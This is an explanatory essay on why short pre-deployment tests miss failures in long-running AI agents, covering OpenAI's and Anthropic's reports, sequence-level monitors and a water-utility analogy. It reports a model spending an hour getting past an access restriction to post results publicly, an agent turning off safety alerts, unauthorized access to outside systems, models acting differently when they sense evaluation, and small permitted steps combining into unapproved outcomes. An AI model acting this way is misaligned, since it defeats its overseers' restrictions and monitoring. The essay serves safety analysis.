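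OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. When some OpenAI staff used it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had missed.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this model often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to an internal chat channel, while the public benchmark asked participants to submit theirs on a public website. The model spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its results on the website. A test that ends soon after a model is first blocked can't show what the model would do with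 more time.

The persistence that helps a model do well on METR's time-horizon measure also gives it more chances to do harm. Small hourly risks add up over a long run, even if the model behaves the same way throughout. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the risk per hour may have risen too.

### One action or the whole sequence

Many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found that a long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

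Something similar could happen at the water utility even if no single request were alarming. The planner asks for a copy of the inspection list to write a report. A week later it suggests that the crews' tablets read from the copy, which loads faster. Then it offers to keep the copy up to date. The engineer might reasonably agree each time, and the crews would end up following a list that she no longer approves.

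Suppose each of these steps is twice as likely to come from a planner that is working around her as from one that isn't. If the odds that the planner is working around her start at 1 to 10,000, one step raises them only to 1 to 5,000, but ten independent steps multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 1 to 10. A reviewer who considers each step afresh never combines this evidence. Steps in the same job are seldom fully independent, so in practice the evidence would build up more slowly.

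OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole sequence so far. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. False alarms matter more in long runs. If a monitor checks after every step and wrongly raises an alarm once in 1,000 checks, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one needless pause. OpenAI deliberately made its first version cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless pauses without weakening the protection.

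In OpenAI's example of the problem, the monitor also had the advantage that the model openly stated its aim, both to the user and in its reasoning. Other models may be less open, and the monitor would then have to infer the aim from their actions alone.

Judging one step at a time can still make sense in training, as in MONA, where it removes the reward for setting up a later hack. But it is a poor way to monitor a system that has already learned to act in long sequences.

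Reviewing the whole sequence shows the supervisor more of the planner's actions without revealing more about their consequences. A monitor could read a month of the utility's planning sessions and find one postponed inspection among thousands of ordinary entries. The other entries wouldn't help unless the monitor already had information that the main was in danger.

### Turning failures into tests

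OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures staff had seen. It reports that improving a model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in use. This is the kind of transfer a developer wants from a test, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

The company also trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and found that it stayed aligned for longer. Some bad behaviour on long tasks may therefore come from lost information, which developers can correct without finding or changing a hidden motive. But a model can remember an instruction and still misread it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, in October 2026 an OpenAI agent interpreted an order not to send chat messages as permission to turn off safety alerts.

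Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The recreated runs did not always match the originals. OpenAI also already knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards, so the test is weaker evidence of how well they catch new kinds of failure. By the time of the report, several weeks after limited access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

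Developers can also build tests from ordinary use. OpenAI uses a method called Deployment Simulation to try to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. The company doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it suits common problems better than rare disasters.

A test built from real events can also stop working as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

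Infobae also describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models often remarked in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and their beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The match between tests and real sessions was approximate, but the result suggests that tests can underestimate as well as overestimate how well models behave in real use, for reasons unrelated to how long the work takes.

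### One day to review a long-running agent

Anthropic met a similar limit when testing its model Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says the company added a 24-hour alignment review before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Anthropic acknowledged that the long-running work it worried about was hard to test in a short period. The institute concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control.

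More computing power would not remove this limit. A thousand copies of a model running for a day produce a thousand days of behaviour, all of it from the first day of a job. Developers could start some copies partway through a saved long session, so that a one-day test covered the fourth day of a job. But the saved sessions would have to come from an earlier model, and the new model might never have got into the same situations.

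### The failures that someone noticed

OpenAI chose which of its failures to write up and how to describe them, so its two reports can't show how often short tests miss failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents involving a loss of control. It also describes agreements giving four outside organizations access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Their reports are not out yet but should be less selective.

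People also caught both of OpenAI's failures fairly quickly because the bad behaviour was visible. Other failures have stayed hidden for longer, even with a complete record. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and disclosed three on 30 July 2026. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including evidence of a fourth incident in January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

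Even so, the long-running model gives some support to both sides of the argument between Alfour and Christiano. The tests missed important failures, as Alfour would have expected. But OpenAI did something like what Christiano hoped for. It limited who could use the model, monitored it, and used the failures to improve both the model and the tests.

This kind of correction depends on failures appearing while the trial is still small. The water utility could let its planner manage one district for three months without any neglected main bursting. The planner might then take over the whole town and postpone 20 inspections a year. If this caused its first burst in year eight, it would have postponed 160 inspections by then. The town could go back to its old planner within a day, as OpenAI went back to the old GPT-4o, but it would still have to find out which other mains were about to fail.
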